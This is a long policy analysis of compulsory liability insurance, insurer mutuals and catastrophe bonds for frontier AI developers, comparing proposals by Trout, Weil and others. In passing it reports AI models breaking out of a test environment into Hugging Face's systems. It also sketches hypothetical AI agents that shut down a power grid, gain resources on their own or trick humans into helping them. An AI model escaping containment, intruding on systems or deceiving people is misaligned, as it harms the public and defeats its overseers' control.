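| $6bn | $500m | $4bn | $1.5bn |

SpaceX would pay nothing beyond its premium for any loss up to about $4.5 billion, so liability gives it little reason to stop a $500 million accident from becoming a $4 billion one. But if Congress refused to pay, SpaceX would still owe the money, whereas a nuclear operator's liability ends at its cap.

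The government's layer rises with inflation, but the $500 million ceiling on required insurance does not. The ceiling would have to be about $1.4 billion to match its 1988 value. The law requires officials to review the dollar limits every year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 51, §50914*, but they don't have to raise them.

The government also agrees, subject to Congress's approval, to pay for risks that insurers exclude because nobody sells cover for them at a reasonable price. If an AI law copied this rule, taxpayers could bear many of the risks that insurers began excluding in 2026.

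### The trucking minimum

The $750,000 minimum applies to companies carrying general freight. Those carrying hazardous freight need $1 million or $5 million in coverage, depending on the danger, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA yanks minimum insurance rulemaking*. US consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the general minimum would have to be about $2.3 million in 2026 to match its 1985 value.

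In 2012 Congress considered raising the minimum insurance for trucks to $1 million, but instead asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to study an increase. The agency reported in 2014 that the existing minimums could not cover the cost of some crashes, according to the National Law Review. It then asked the public for evidence about raising them. Fleet Owner's *Proposed truck insurance hike to be tossed* (2017) puts the proposed minimum at $4 million.

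The agency received 2,181 comments and dropped the idea in 2017. In its Federal Register notice (2017), it said it still lacked data on how much premiums would rise, how far companies' existing cover exceeded the minimum, and how often claims exceeded the minimum. Without those figures it could not do the cost-benefit analysis needed to justify a higher minimum, so the old one, which needed no new evidence, stayed in force.

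Two trucking associations had opposed the increase, arguing that only about 1% of crashes cost more than $750,000, according to the trade magazine Overdrive. One, which represents owner-drivers, said the increase would put small truckers out of business. The Texas oil bonds suggest that this could well be true of some. But the 1% figure is a poor argument against more cover. If 99 crashes cost $50,000 each and one costs $10 million, only 1% exceed the minimum, but that one crash accounts for two-thirds of the harm.

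In July 2026 a Texas jury awarded $604 million over a single fatal crash, about 800 times the minimum. The jury placed the largest share of responsibility on C.H. Robinson, a broker that arranges freight transport, according to *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026). The company plans to appeal. The verdict shows why victims of a small trucking company might look for a richer defendant, though it is not a guide to the cost of a typical crash.

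### Fixed sums for driverless cars and AI

Before testing driverless cars on public roads, a company in California must have $5 million of cover, through insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself. The amount is the same for one car as for several hundred, and a single injury can cost more. Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, reportedly paid a pedestrian more than $8 million after one of its cars dragged her along a San Francisco street in 2023. A start-up without a wealthy parent company might have had only the $5 million to compensate her.

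In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance, in fixed amounts, for operators of "high-risk" AI systems. Operators would have been strictly liable for up to €2 million for death and injury, and up to €1 million for property damage and some other economic losses, and their insurance would have had to match these caps. Each cap was a total for everyone harmed by the same operation of a system, so 200 injured people would have had to share €2 million, an average of €10,000 each. The caps might be enough for the harm done by a faulty delivery robot, but not for a disaster caused by a frontier model.

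The Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, so it asked the European Commission to propose a law. The Commission's 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, left out strict liability for AI operators and compulsory insurance. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Five ways to set the amount

Besides fixed sums and modelled losses, governments use three other methods to set the amount. For tankers, it rises with the ship's size. For coal mines, it is based on the cost of repairing the land. For the first layer of nuclear insurance, operators must buy as much as insurers will sell.

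| Method | Accuracy | Ease of evasion | Upkeep | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Poor, because it ignores differences between companies | Hard for any company the law covers | Someone must keep raising it | Little to set it, more to justify an increase |
| Scaled to size | Good only if size predicts harm | Easy if companies can shrink the measure | The rate must keep up with prices | A reliable measure of size |
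| Modelled loss | Good if experts understand the accidents | Companies can dispute or slant the inputs | New calculation for each licence | Probabilities and costs of many accidents |
| Cost of repair | Good for damage that is sure to happen | Companies can submit low estimates | Regular new estimates | Contractors' prices |
| What the market will sell | Poor, because it follows insurers' appetite for risk | Hard for companies, but insurers can offer less | Almost none | Almost none for the regulator |

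A fixed sum would be the easiest to apply to frontier developers, but it would go out of date even faster than the trucking minimum. A $1 billion requirement would be less than 1% of Anthropic's cash in 2026, though it might have kept the company out of the market a few years earlier. Linking the sum to consumer prices would not help much, because a developer's valuation can rise fivefold in six months.

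To scale the requirement to size, a regulator would need something to measure. Suppose developer A has a popular chatbot and developer B has a more capable model that it is still testing. The rates in the table are invented.

| Measure and rate | Developer A | Developer B | A must cover | B must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, at $10 each | 500 million | None | $5bn | Nothing |
| Yearly revenue, at 10% | $20bn | None | $2bn | Nothing |
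| Training compute, at $1bn per 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | $1bn | $5bn |

B would have to hold cover only if the requirement were based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. B could still do harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment, where the number of paying customers made no difference.

But developers can reduce the compute they report by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by finding methods that produce a better model from the same number of calculations. The regulator would have to count the larger model's training too, and keep changing the rate as methods improved.

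A developer's revenue is a better guide to what it can pay than to the harm it could do. Most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, so the law would have to count only its AI revenue, which Alphabet could then reduce by giving its AI away with other products. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights for anyone to use may earn nothing from it.

The number of users is a sensible measure for common harms such as bad medical advice, but a single user could start a pandemic. People who use a model through another company's product are also hard to count.

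Setting the amount by the cost of repair would work for the narrow tasks an AI developer's bond could secure, such as guarding the weights of a bankrupt company's model, but not for a pandemic, because no contractor could quote a price for undoing one.

Requiring developers to buy as much insurance as the market will sell would be an easy way to start, but in 2026 it would produce only a few hundred million dollars of cover, and less if more insurers withdrew. The amount might grow as insurers gained experience, though the first layer of nuclear liability insurance has not kept up with inflation.

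### Why a modelled loss is so hard for AI

The FAA calculates the chance of 30 casualties from things it can study separately, such as how often rockets fail, how debris falls and where people live, because there are no past injuries to the public to base the calculation on.

A similar calculation for an AI-assisted pandemic would require estimating the chances that someone tries to use the model to make a pathogen, that the model's safeguards fail, and that the person then succeeds. Safety tests can help estimate the second, but attackers, unlike falling debris, learn from failure and look for weaknesses.

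Suppose experts' best guesses for these three probabilities multiply to a 1 in 1 million chance each year of a $200 billion disaster. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 billion. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, the developer would need $200 billion of cover at the high end of that range, while the disaster would not count at the low end. A regulator would have no good way to tell which was right, and the developer would have a strong financial incentive to argue for the lower probability.

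The threshold also needs a unit, such as a launch or a year. The FAA measures risk per launch, but a frontier model may answer a trillion questions a year. If the annual chance of a disaster is 0.1%, the average chance per answer is 1 in 1,000 trillion. A regulator that applied the FAA's threshold to each answer would leave the disaster out when setting the required amount.

Counting by year would solve that problem, since 0.1% is far above 1 in 10 million. But the regulator would then have to demand $200 billion of cover, which nobody sells. It would be under pressure to choose a threshold that gave an affordable amount, much as the FAA chose one that gave a measurable amount. The EU's capital rules for insurers, for example, are designed around losses with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a year. With that threshold, a disaster with a 0.1% annual chance would not count towards the required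 cover. Keeping the strict threshold but adding the launch law's $500 million ceiling would be little better, because the cover would pay for only 0.25% of the harm.

A regulator could avoid estimating probabilities by choosing a disaster and requiring enough cover to pay for it. Lloyd's of London similarly asks its insurers to calculate what they would lose in specified disasters, such as a major hurricane. An AI regulator might choose a cyberattack as costly as NotPetya and require $10 billion of cover from every developer whose model could carry one out. The regulator would still have to judge what each model could do, and $10 billion would cover only 5% of the losses in a $200 billion disaster. But legislators could see which disaster the requirement was based on and debate whether it was the right one.

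## Compulsory insurance for frontier AI: the proposals and their critics

A law requiring frontier developers to carry insurance would have to specify how much cover they need, which harms it includes, who may sell it, and whether victims can sue anyone besides the developer. Trout has answered these questions in the most detail, in a short paper in 2024 and a much longer article in December 2025. Weil also wants compulsory cover, mainly to replace auditors whom developers choose and pay. The American scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because insurers have done so little to make computer networks safer.

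### Trout's 2024 proposal

In 2024 Trout proposed special liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have caused them. A statute might define these events by the size of the loss, the way the system failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The rules could therefore apply to an accident that did $50 million of damage but came close to doing far more.

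The developer's liability for these events would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so they could claim only against the developer and not against a business using its model. Trout argues that as models become more autonomous, developers are increasingly the ones who can prevent accidents most cheaply. Exclusive liability also makes the risk easier to insure. If a developer and ten of its customers could all owe damages for one accident, an insurer that covered several of them might have to pay several times. If only the developer is liable, insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk on that accident behind one policy.

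The disadvantage is that a bank that carelessly let an AI agent control its payment systems would owe its victims nothing, like an oil company that hires an unsafe tanker.

Trout would also cap the developer's liability, though well above what it could be expected to pay. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. That is doubtful for precautions that limit damage. Suppose quick detection would shrink a $300 billion disaster to $200 billion. Alphabet, with net assets of $325 billion, could pay for either, so without a cap quick detection would save it $100 billion. A $200 billion cap would remove that saving.

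He gives several reasons for making insurance compulsory besides developers' inability to pay. One is the winner's curse. Auction winners are often the bidders who most overestimated the item's value, and the most successful developers may similarly be those who most underestimate the danger. Premiums would make them pay now for the risk of a distant disaster, at a price set by an insurer instead of their own guess. Compulsory cover also stops the safest developers from opting out, which would leave insurers with only the worst risks and raise the price for everyone.

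### A weak mandate and a strong one

The 2024 paper did not specify how much cover developers should carry or who could provide it. By December 2025 Trout had concluded that getting these wrong would make the law almost useless, and he compared two designs.

| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
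| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific, named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may insure | Any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a high rating for financial strength, and no captives |

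Insurers could easily meet the weak mandate. Trout expects several that specialise in unusual risks to compete for the business. They would exclude catastrophes, study the risk a little, and learn the rest from claims. Some might charge too little, to win customers and collect data. Forbidding them to exclude catastrophes would help somewhat, but a $100 million policy covering everything would not justify hiring a team of experts on AI disasters. Trout quotes an industry insider's guess that an insurer might at best form a working group, and at worst give the work to someone already too busy.

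The strong mandate is supposed to make insurers examine risks closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get much more scrutiny than smaller ones. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on one customer also has to work out in advance how a disaster might happen, rather than learn from experience.

The ban on captives is essential to this design. Trout expects that the largest developers would use captives if they were allowed, which might leave smaller developers with nobody willing to insure them. A captive belongs to the company whose optimism the insurance is supposed to correct. It also has no other customers, so it has little reason to protect its reputation by refusing a bad risk.

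A developer could get around the ban if it applied only to the insurer named on the policy. In the 1990s First Line guaranteed tankers under contracts that made the shipowner repay every claim. An AI developer could similarly pay a highly rated insurer to issue the policy, while the developer's captive agreed to reimburse all losses. To prevent this, the law would have to require the outside insurer to keep a substantial share of the risk.

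Naming the catastrophes a policy covers lets insurers know what risks they are taking on, but it creates another gap, because the policy would not pay for a disaster nobody had thought to name.

### What a policy would cost

Trout estimates from his conversations with insurers that a few of them would sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. At the rates he gives for typical cyber insurance, 0.05% to 0.5%, the same amount of cover would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million.

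Trout reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. If an insurer charged $24 million for the $300 million policy and expected to pay out half of that premium, it would be assuming a 4% chance each year of paying out the full $300 million. The insurer may believe this, but it is more likely charging extra because it does not know the probability.

The leading developers could afford such prices. A $2 billion policy at 10% would cost $200 million a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $120 million a day. But perhaps no insurer would sell the policy. Trout expects insurers to refuse if the required cover is much above $500 million, so his strong mandate would require at least four times what the market would probably provide.

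Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium, the system is working. This is reasonable if the premium reflects the danger. But if insurers refuse to cover any developer at any price, their refusal does not distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory" and proposes two ways to make that insurance available.

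### A developers' mutual or a forced pool

Trout prefers that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Suppose five developers each needed $2 billion of cover and each paid the mutual $200 million a year. After two years without a claim, it would have $2 billion, enough to pay one claim in full. An ordinary insurer's shareholders would keep the profit from those years, while a mutual could return it to its members or spend it on safety research that helps them all. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

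If the developers failed to agree, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers each take a share of a risk that none of them wants alone. For example, 40 insurers could each take $50 million of a $2 billion policy. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, so the threat of creating it would give developers a reason to form the mutual themselves. But if the pool insured all five developers and one shared flaw led to a full claim on each policy, every insurer would lose $250 million. Insurers might raise other customers' prices to prepare for such a loss.

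Either body would probably be the only seller of the required insurance. Trout sees this as an advantage, as he does in the nuclear industry. Weil instead relies on competition to keep prices accurate, but a developer could then buy from whichever insurer most underestimated the risk (the winner's curse).

The proposal for a mutual became more prominent in September 2026 with *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani 2026). Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for research. They argue that courts are too slow for this work, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement written by lawyers rather than an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and might gain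 from a law requiring it, although the company did not fund Trout's 2025 article.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to a mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 to insure houses against fire. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. That is a good example of a mutual preventing losses, but fires were common and anyone could see whether a house was made of wood.

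A mutual could work even if its members compete with each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that many of the largest American law firms insure themselves through mutuals while competing for the same clients. But a law firm can usually find another insurer if its mutual rejects it. If an AI mutual were the only source of compulsory cover, its members could shut out a new rival by refusing to insure it, so a regulator would have to hear appeals.

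The mutual's effect on safety would also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often judge a company's care against industry practice. If a mutual paid for research into a better way of containing models, any member that did not adopt it would become easier to sue, and the mutual would have to pay. Trout therefore expects a sole insurer under negligence to bring careless companies up to the usual standard, but to have less incentive to raise it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the mutual pays for accidents regardless of the standard.

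In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb frequent, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would back reinsurance for extreme ones. Trout's mutual, which would cover catastrophic losses, would fill a larger gap than Stetler's pool because private insurers already sell some cover for small AI losses.

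### Insurers instead of hired auditors

Weil developed his July 2026 proposal in response to a popular idea for regulating AI through private auditors. The government would decide what level of safety it wanted and license "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers met it. Supporters say private experts understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster. Under most versions, the developer chooses and pays its auditor.

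Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies selling risky securities paid the agencies to rate them and could switch agencies if a rating was too low. The government could withdraw a lenient AI auditor's licence, but it would need the expertise to recognise leniency, and the reason for using auditors was that it lacked that expertise.

Insurers, like auditors, want the developer's business, but an insurer loses money if it is too lenient. An auditor that earns, say, $5 million a year from a developer might lose that contract and its reputation if it approved a dangerous model, while an insurer could have to pay out a $300 million policy. The insurer could hire the same experts as the auditor and make further cover conditional on fixing the problems they found. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers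 could pay.

Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed to know which devices could start fires in the buildings they insured. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but pressure from their customers keeps the arrangement working. Weil wants insurers to put similar pressure on AI developers.

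He concedes that premiums will hardly reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. The policy limit has the same effect at a lower level of loss. For example, a developer with a $2 billion policy might have a 2% chance each year of a $500 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $200 billion disaster.

| | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected payout per year |
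|---|---|---|
| $500m accident | $10m | $10m |
| $200bn disaster | $200m | $2m |
| Total | $210m | $12m |

The disaster accounts for 95% of the expected harm but only 17% of what the insurer expects to pay. Halving the chance of the disaster would reduce expected harm to society by $100 million a year but lower a fair premium by only $1 million, whereas halving the chance of the smaller accident would lower the premium by $5 million.

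Weil replies that the same precautions often reduce both risks. Better security against theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents would prevent many ordinary accidents and some disasters. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved the kind of failures that could also lead to something much worse. But the overlap is only partial, since making a model refuse to help with a biological weapon might prevent a pandemic without preventing any of the hacking or faulty advice that produces most claims.

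For the remaining risks, he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government make insurers estimate what the most severe AI risks would cost them, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The estimates would reveal which insurers could not pay, and might draw attention to disasters insurers had never considered.

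### The warning from cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking is the closest existing test of whether insurers can make software companies safer. Schwarcz and Wolff argued in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the record of this insurance is discouraging. Insurers have poor data, because companies don't like to disclose attacks and attackers keep changing their methods. Insurers also monitor customers weakly. They base much of the premium on a company's size and industry, which are easy to find out, but it is harder for them to tell whether the company's security is good.

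Their third complaint is that lawyers can limit what cyber insurers learn from attacks. After an attack, the insurer often sends its customer to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. The lawyer mainly wants to protect the customer in court, so the investigators may write down as little as possible about what went wrong. The insurer then lacks information it needs to advise other customers better.

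Trout accepts that pricing each AI company's risk will be very difficult, but thinks insurers have handled cyber risk better than critics suggest. His main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. The NotPetya attack in 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but the US cyber insurance loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years. Only about 5% of the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies between 2015 and 2017 paid out more than they collected. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the rush to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic, but have since returned to normal.

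These figures show that insurers charged enough in total, but not that they made their customers safer. Suppose one company has a 1% chance each year of a $10 million claim and another has a 5% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge each $600,000. It would collect $1.2 million and pay out $600,000 on average, a healthy loss ratio of 50%, but neither company could lower its premium by improving its security. Trout acknowledges that the totals show little about how accurately insurers price each customer, and that insurers also stay profitable by excluding catastrophes.

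The record also does not include a real catastrophe. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a cyber disaster expected once in 250 years would cause $30 billion in insured American losses, ten times what NotPetya cost insurers.

Trout's other replies are stronger. An insurer that cannot calculate the right discount for a precaution can still refuse to cover a company without it. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to use multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. A crude premium can also discourage a company from doing too much of something dangerous, even if it doesn't reward care. Finally, a government regulator would face the same shortage of knowledge about AI as an insurer.

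He also found that insurers coped fairly well with other rare disasters when they had already considered the danger. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 reasonably well. Companies that insured businesses against lost income took heavy losses, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and some courts rejected their attempts to exclude pandemics. This supports making insurers study specific AI disasters in advance, though it does not show that they could tell a careful developer from a careless one.

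### What an insurer could see inside an AI laboratory

An insurer would probably find security the easiest part of a developer's work to judge. It could check who has access to model weights, hire hackers to try to steal them, and test whether sealed environments are secure. An inspector could have looked for the weakened safeguards and failure of containment that, according to Weil, were involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

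Insurers would find it harder to judge decisions that managers make under pressure. A developer might run every safety test in its plan but explain away a worrying result because a rival was about to release a better model. An inspector could read the test report and still not know whether a more cautious company would have delayed. The risk also changes quickly. Weil suggests that a new training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or an unexpected capability should trigger a fresh assessment. But the developer would learn of these first, so the policy would have to penalise it for hiding them. If the insurer paid victims and then recovered the money from the developer, victims would still be compensated, and concealment would be costly for the developer as long as it could still pay.

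A mandate would help insurers examine models that developers now keep from them, because a developer that needs cover cannot turn every inspector away. Weil expects insurers to charge secretive companies more because they are hard to assess. At Trout's prices, though, the difference between the cheapest and the most expensive $300 million policy is $12 million a year, or what Anthropic earned in about two and a half hours. A developer might gladly pay that to protect its secrets, so insurers' power to refuse cover would matter much more than their power to raise the price.

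An insurer might hesitate to refuse cover to a leading developer, since refusal would shut the developer down. Tanker and nuclear insurers can refuse a customer more easily because a single ship or reactor is a small part of its industry. A sole AI insurer would probably need a regulator's support before refusing a leading developer.

The problem with lawyers could be less serious for AI if liability were strict. Under negligence, a frank report about a developer's mistakes helps victims prove that the developer was careless. Under strict liability, victims don't need to prove carelessness, so the developer has less reason to prevent investigators from writing the report, though it might still worry about punitive damages or criminal charges.

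Frontier AI therefore seems to fall between the two cases in Shavell's model. Insurers could probably see enough to improve security and containment, but not enough to set a premium that rewarded every worthwhile precaution. Trout's mutual would have the best chance of judging the remaining precautions, because its members' engineers would know what to look for. But the members would be competitors, with reason to exaggerate one another's faults or to agree on an easy standard for everyone.

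### Where the law stood in December 2026

Compulsory insurance for frontier developers was still a proposal in December 2026. Congress was considering other approaches, especially audits and easier lawsuits.

Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. Weil says it would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors to examine their risk management and report to federal overseers. He wants Congress to amend the bill to link these audits to insurance. The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, with civil penalties if they failed to comply.

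States have also experimented with private auditors. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot program with up to five auditors, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill would have gone further by shielding approved developers from some lawsuits, but it failed. Such a shield would work against compulsory insurance, because an insurer pays only what its customer owes.

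Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026. The draft concerns harm by AI agents, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

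Some Republicans also want developers to face more liability. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had earlier joined Dick Durbin, a Democrat, in sponsoring the *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill that would apply product liability to AI.

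Under the AI LEAD Act, a business using an AI system could ask a court to dismiss it from a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, but might have to stay in the case if the developer was bankrupt, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Unlike Trout's exclusive liability, this rule would give business customers a reason to prefer rich or well-insured developers.

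Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. If cover became compulsory, insurers might lobby lawmakers to limit liability, because that would save them money. Trout thinks this danger is modest, citing a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s.

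Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks both support the Trump administration's reliance on existing liability law instead of new safety rules, Eastland reports. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not specify the consequences for companies that failed to do so. The White House and several leading developers also agreed to a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that month. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

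Existing law may not be able to do what the administration wants. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts doubt existing law covers AI agents acting on their own.

Clearer liability and compulsory insurance would affect rich and poor developers very differently. The table shows the average amount a developer and its insurer would together pay if the developer's model caused a $200 billion disaster. The amounts exclude premiums and legal costs, and assume the developer still has its money after the disaster.

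| | Developer with $131bn | Start-up with $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Courts hold it liable half the time, no insurance | $65.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Courts hold it liable half the time, $2bn of cover | $66.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Courts always hold it liable, no insurance | $131bn | $1bn |
| Courts always hold it liable, $2bn of cover | $133bn | $3bn |

For a company as rich as Anthropic, a law that made liability certain would add $65.5 billion to the average payment, while a $2 billion insurance requirement alone would add only $1 billion. A bill like the CLAIM Act could therefore put far more of a leading developer's money at risk than Trout's strong mandate would. At such a company, the mandate would mainly add an inspector who could withhold cover. For the start-up, insurance would add more to the average payment than clearer liability would.

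## Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

A developer that cannot buy enough insurance might pay investors to take on some of its risk instead. Pension funds and hedge funds already bear part of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes by holding catastrophe bonds. In January 2026 Weil and Daniel Reti proposed similar bonds for AI disasters.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Hurricane Andrew put eight American insurers out of business in 1992, and the surviving insurers began to look for money outside their own industry. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) explains the bonds they developed, using the example of one that protected the insurer American Family against a bad year for tornadoes.

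American Family was the sponsor, the party that wanted protection. In November 2010 a separate company, Mariah Re, sold $100 million of three-year bonds on its behalf and put the investors' money in a fund of US Treasury securities. American Family paid Mariah Re $6.25 million a year, which Mariah Re passed on to the investors as a 6.25% coupon, plus any interest the fund earned.

The contract also set a trigger, the event that makes a bond pay out. If storms cost the whole insurance industry more than $825 million, American Family would receive a dollar for each further dollar of industry losses, up to $100 million. Otherwise the investors would get all their money back after three years.

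The following spring brought hundreds of tornadoes. By 31 October 2011, the firm estimating the industry's losses put them at $836.6 million, so the investors stood to lose $11.6 million. Four weeks later, the firm reclassified one Kansas storm from "non-metro" to "metro", which gave the storm more weight in its formula. This raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and the investors lost their entire investment.

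American Family could be sure of its $100 million because Mariah Re already held the money. An ordinary insurer promises more than it has, so a disaster that hits many customers at once can bankrupt it. A catastrophe bond has a dollar in the account for every dollar of cover, so payment doesn't depend on the investors staying solvent. Holding the investors' money in a separate company also keeps it out of the sponsor's bankruptcy, according to Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021). This cover is expensive because each dollar can back only one promise.

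A catastrophe bond can default if the collateral held to pay claims loses value. Four bonds defaulted in the 2008 financial crisis although no insured disaster had happened, according to *A Comprehensive Overview of the Insurance-Linked Securities Market*, a report from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators. Their collateral included risky assets, and Lehman Brothers, which was supposed to protect it against losses, had collapsed. Later bonds have mostly held their collateral in Treasury funds.

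A catastrophe bond normally pays out to its sponsor. If the sponsor were a bankrupt AI developer, victims would have to share the money with its other creditors, so an AI catastrophe bond should pay victims directly or through a trust.

### Reti and Weil's proposal

Most sponsors of catastrophe bonds are insurers, but Wharton notes that large companies such as Disney have used them too. In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil propose that frontier developers do the same, and say regulators could make this a condition of a licence. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures exposure to AI risk and might gain business from such a market.

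They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Investors want much more than that in return for an uncertain risk, so Reti and Weil add a further four to six times the expected loss:

- Low estimate: 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% a year
- High estimate: 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would cover a 14% coupon on about $350 million of bonds, or a 10% coupon on $500 million. If they issued bonds separately, each developer could issue about $70 million to $100 million.

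The $10 million is little for the leading developers. If each developer paid $100 million, the same coupon rates would support roughly $3.6 billion to $5 billion. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and growing investor confidence.

Even a $5 billion bond would cover only a tiny share of the losses from the worst disasters. The economists Cutler and Summers estimate in *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"* that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. About $7.6 trillion of that is lost output, and most of the rest is the value they put on deaths and illness. IFP, a think tank, later checked the estimate in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) and also arrived at about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. A $500 million bond would cover 1/32,000 of a $16 trillion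 loss, and a $5 billion bond would cover 1/3,200. The bonds could do more for victims of a disaster costing a few billion dollars.

For a rich developer, depositing its own cash is also cheaper than issuing a catastrophe bond. If cash on deposit earns six percentage points less than it would in the business, as in the earlier example of a deposited bond, a $100 million deposit would cost the developer $6 million a year, plus an expected loss of $2 million. The same cover from a catastrophe bond would cost $10 million to $14 million, and would put investors' money at stake instead of the developer's. The catastrophe bond makes more sense for a start-up without $100 million to spare, or if investors would examine the developer more closely than a regulator could.

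### Three triggers and one power failure

Suppose a utility gives an AI agent access to its control software, and the agent shuts down part of the power grid. Eight million customers lose electricity for two days, at a cost of $6 billion. The agent runs on a model from developer A, which has a $100 million catastrophe bond. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger, and each would apply differently to this blackout.

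| Trigger | When the money arrives | Likely errors | Effect on A's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court orders A to pay damages | After years | Few, if the case reaches judgment | Strongest, because only A's own liability counts |
| At least 5 million customers lose power for 24 hours | Within weeks | Pays for storms, or misses a slightly shorter blackout | Weak unless the trigger identifies A's model |
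| AI causes over $3 billion of insured losses across the industry | Within months | Disputes over which losses AI caused | Weakest, because other developers' accidents count too |

Under the court trigger, A would probably blame the utility for trusting the agent, and the case might last five years. The Chicago Fed found that bonds tied to a sponsor's own losses took two to three years on average to pay, compared with three months for bonds tied to industry losses or physical measurements. The contract would also have to hold the investors' money long past the bond's end date, in case A lost, and specify what happens if A settles.

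Grid operators could confirm the size of the blackout within days, but the contract would need a separate test of whether an AI system was responsible. Reti and Weil's example of a measurable event is an AI gaining access by itself to resources above some threshold. A reader who commented on their article asked what would happen if the AI had tricked a human into helping it. Investigators might need months to determine whether it had, which would make the trigger much slower.

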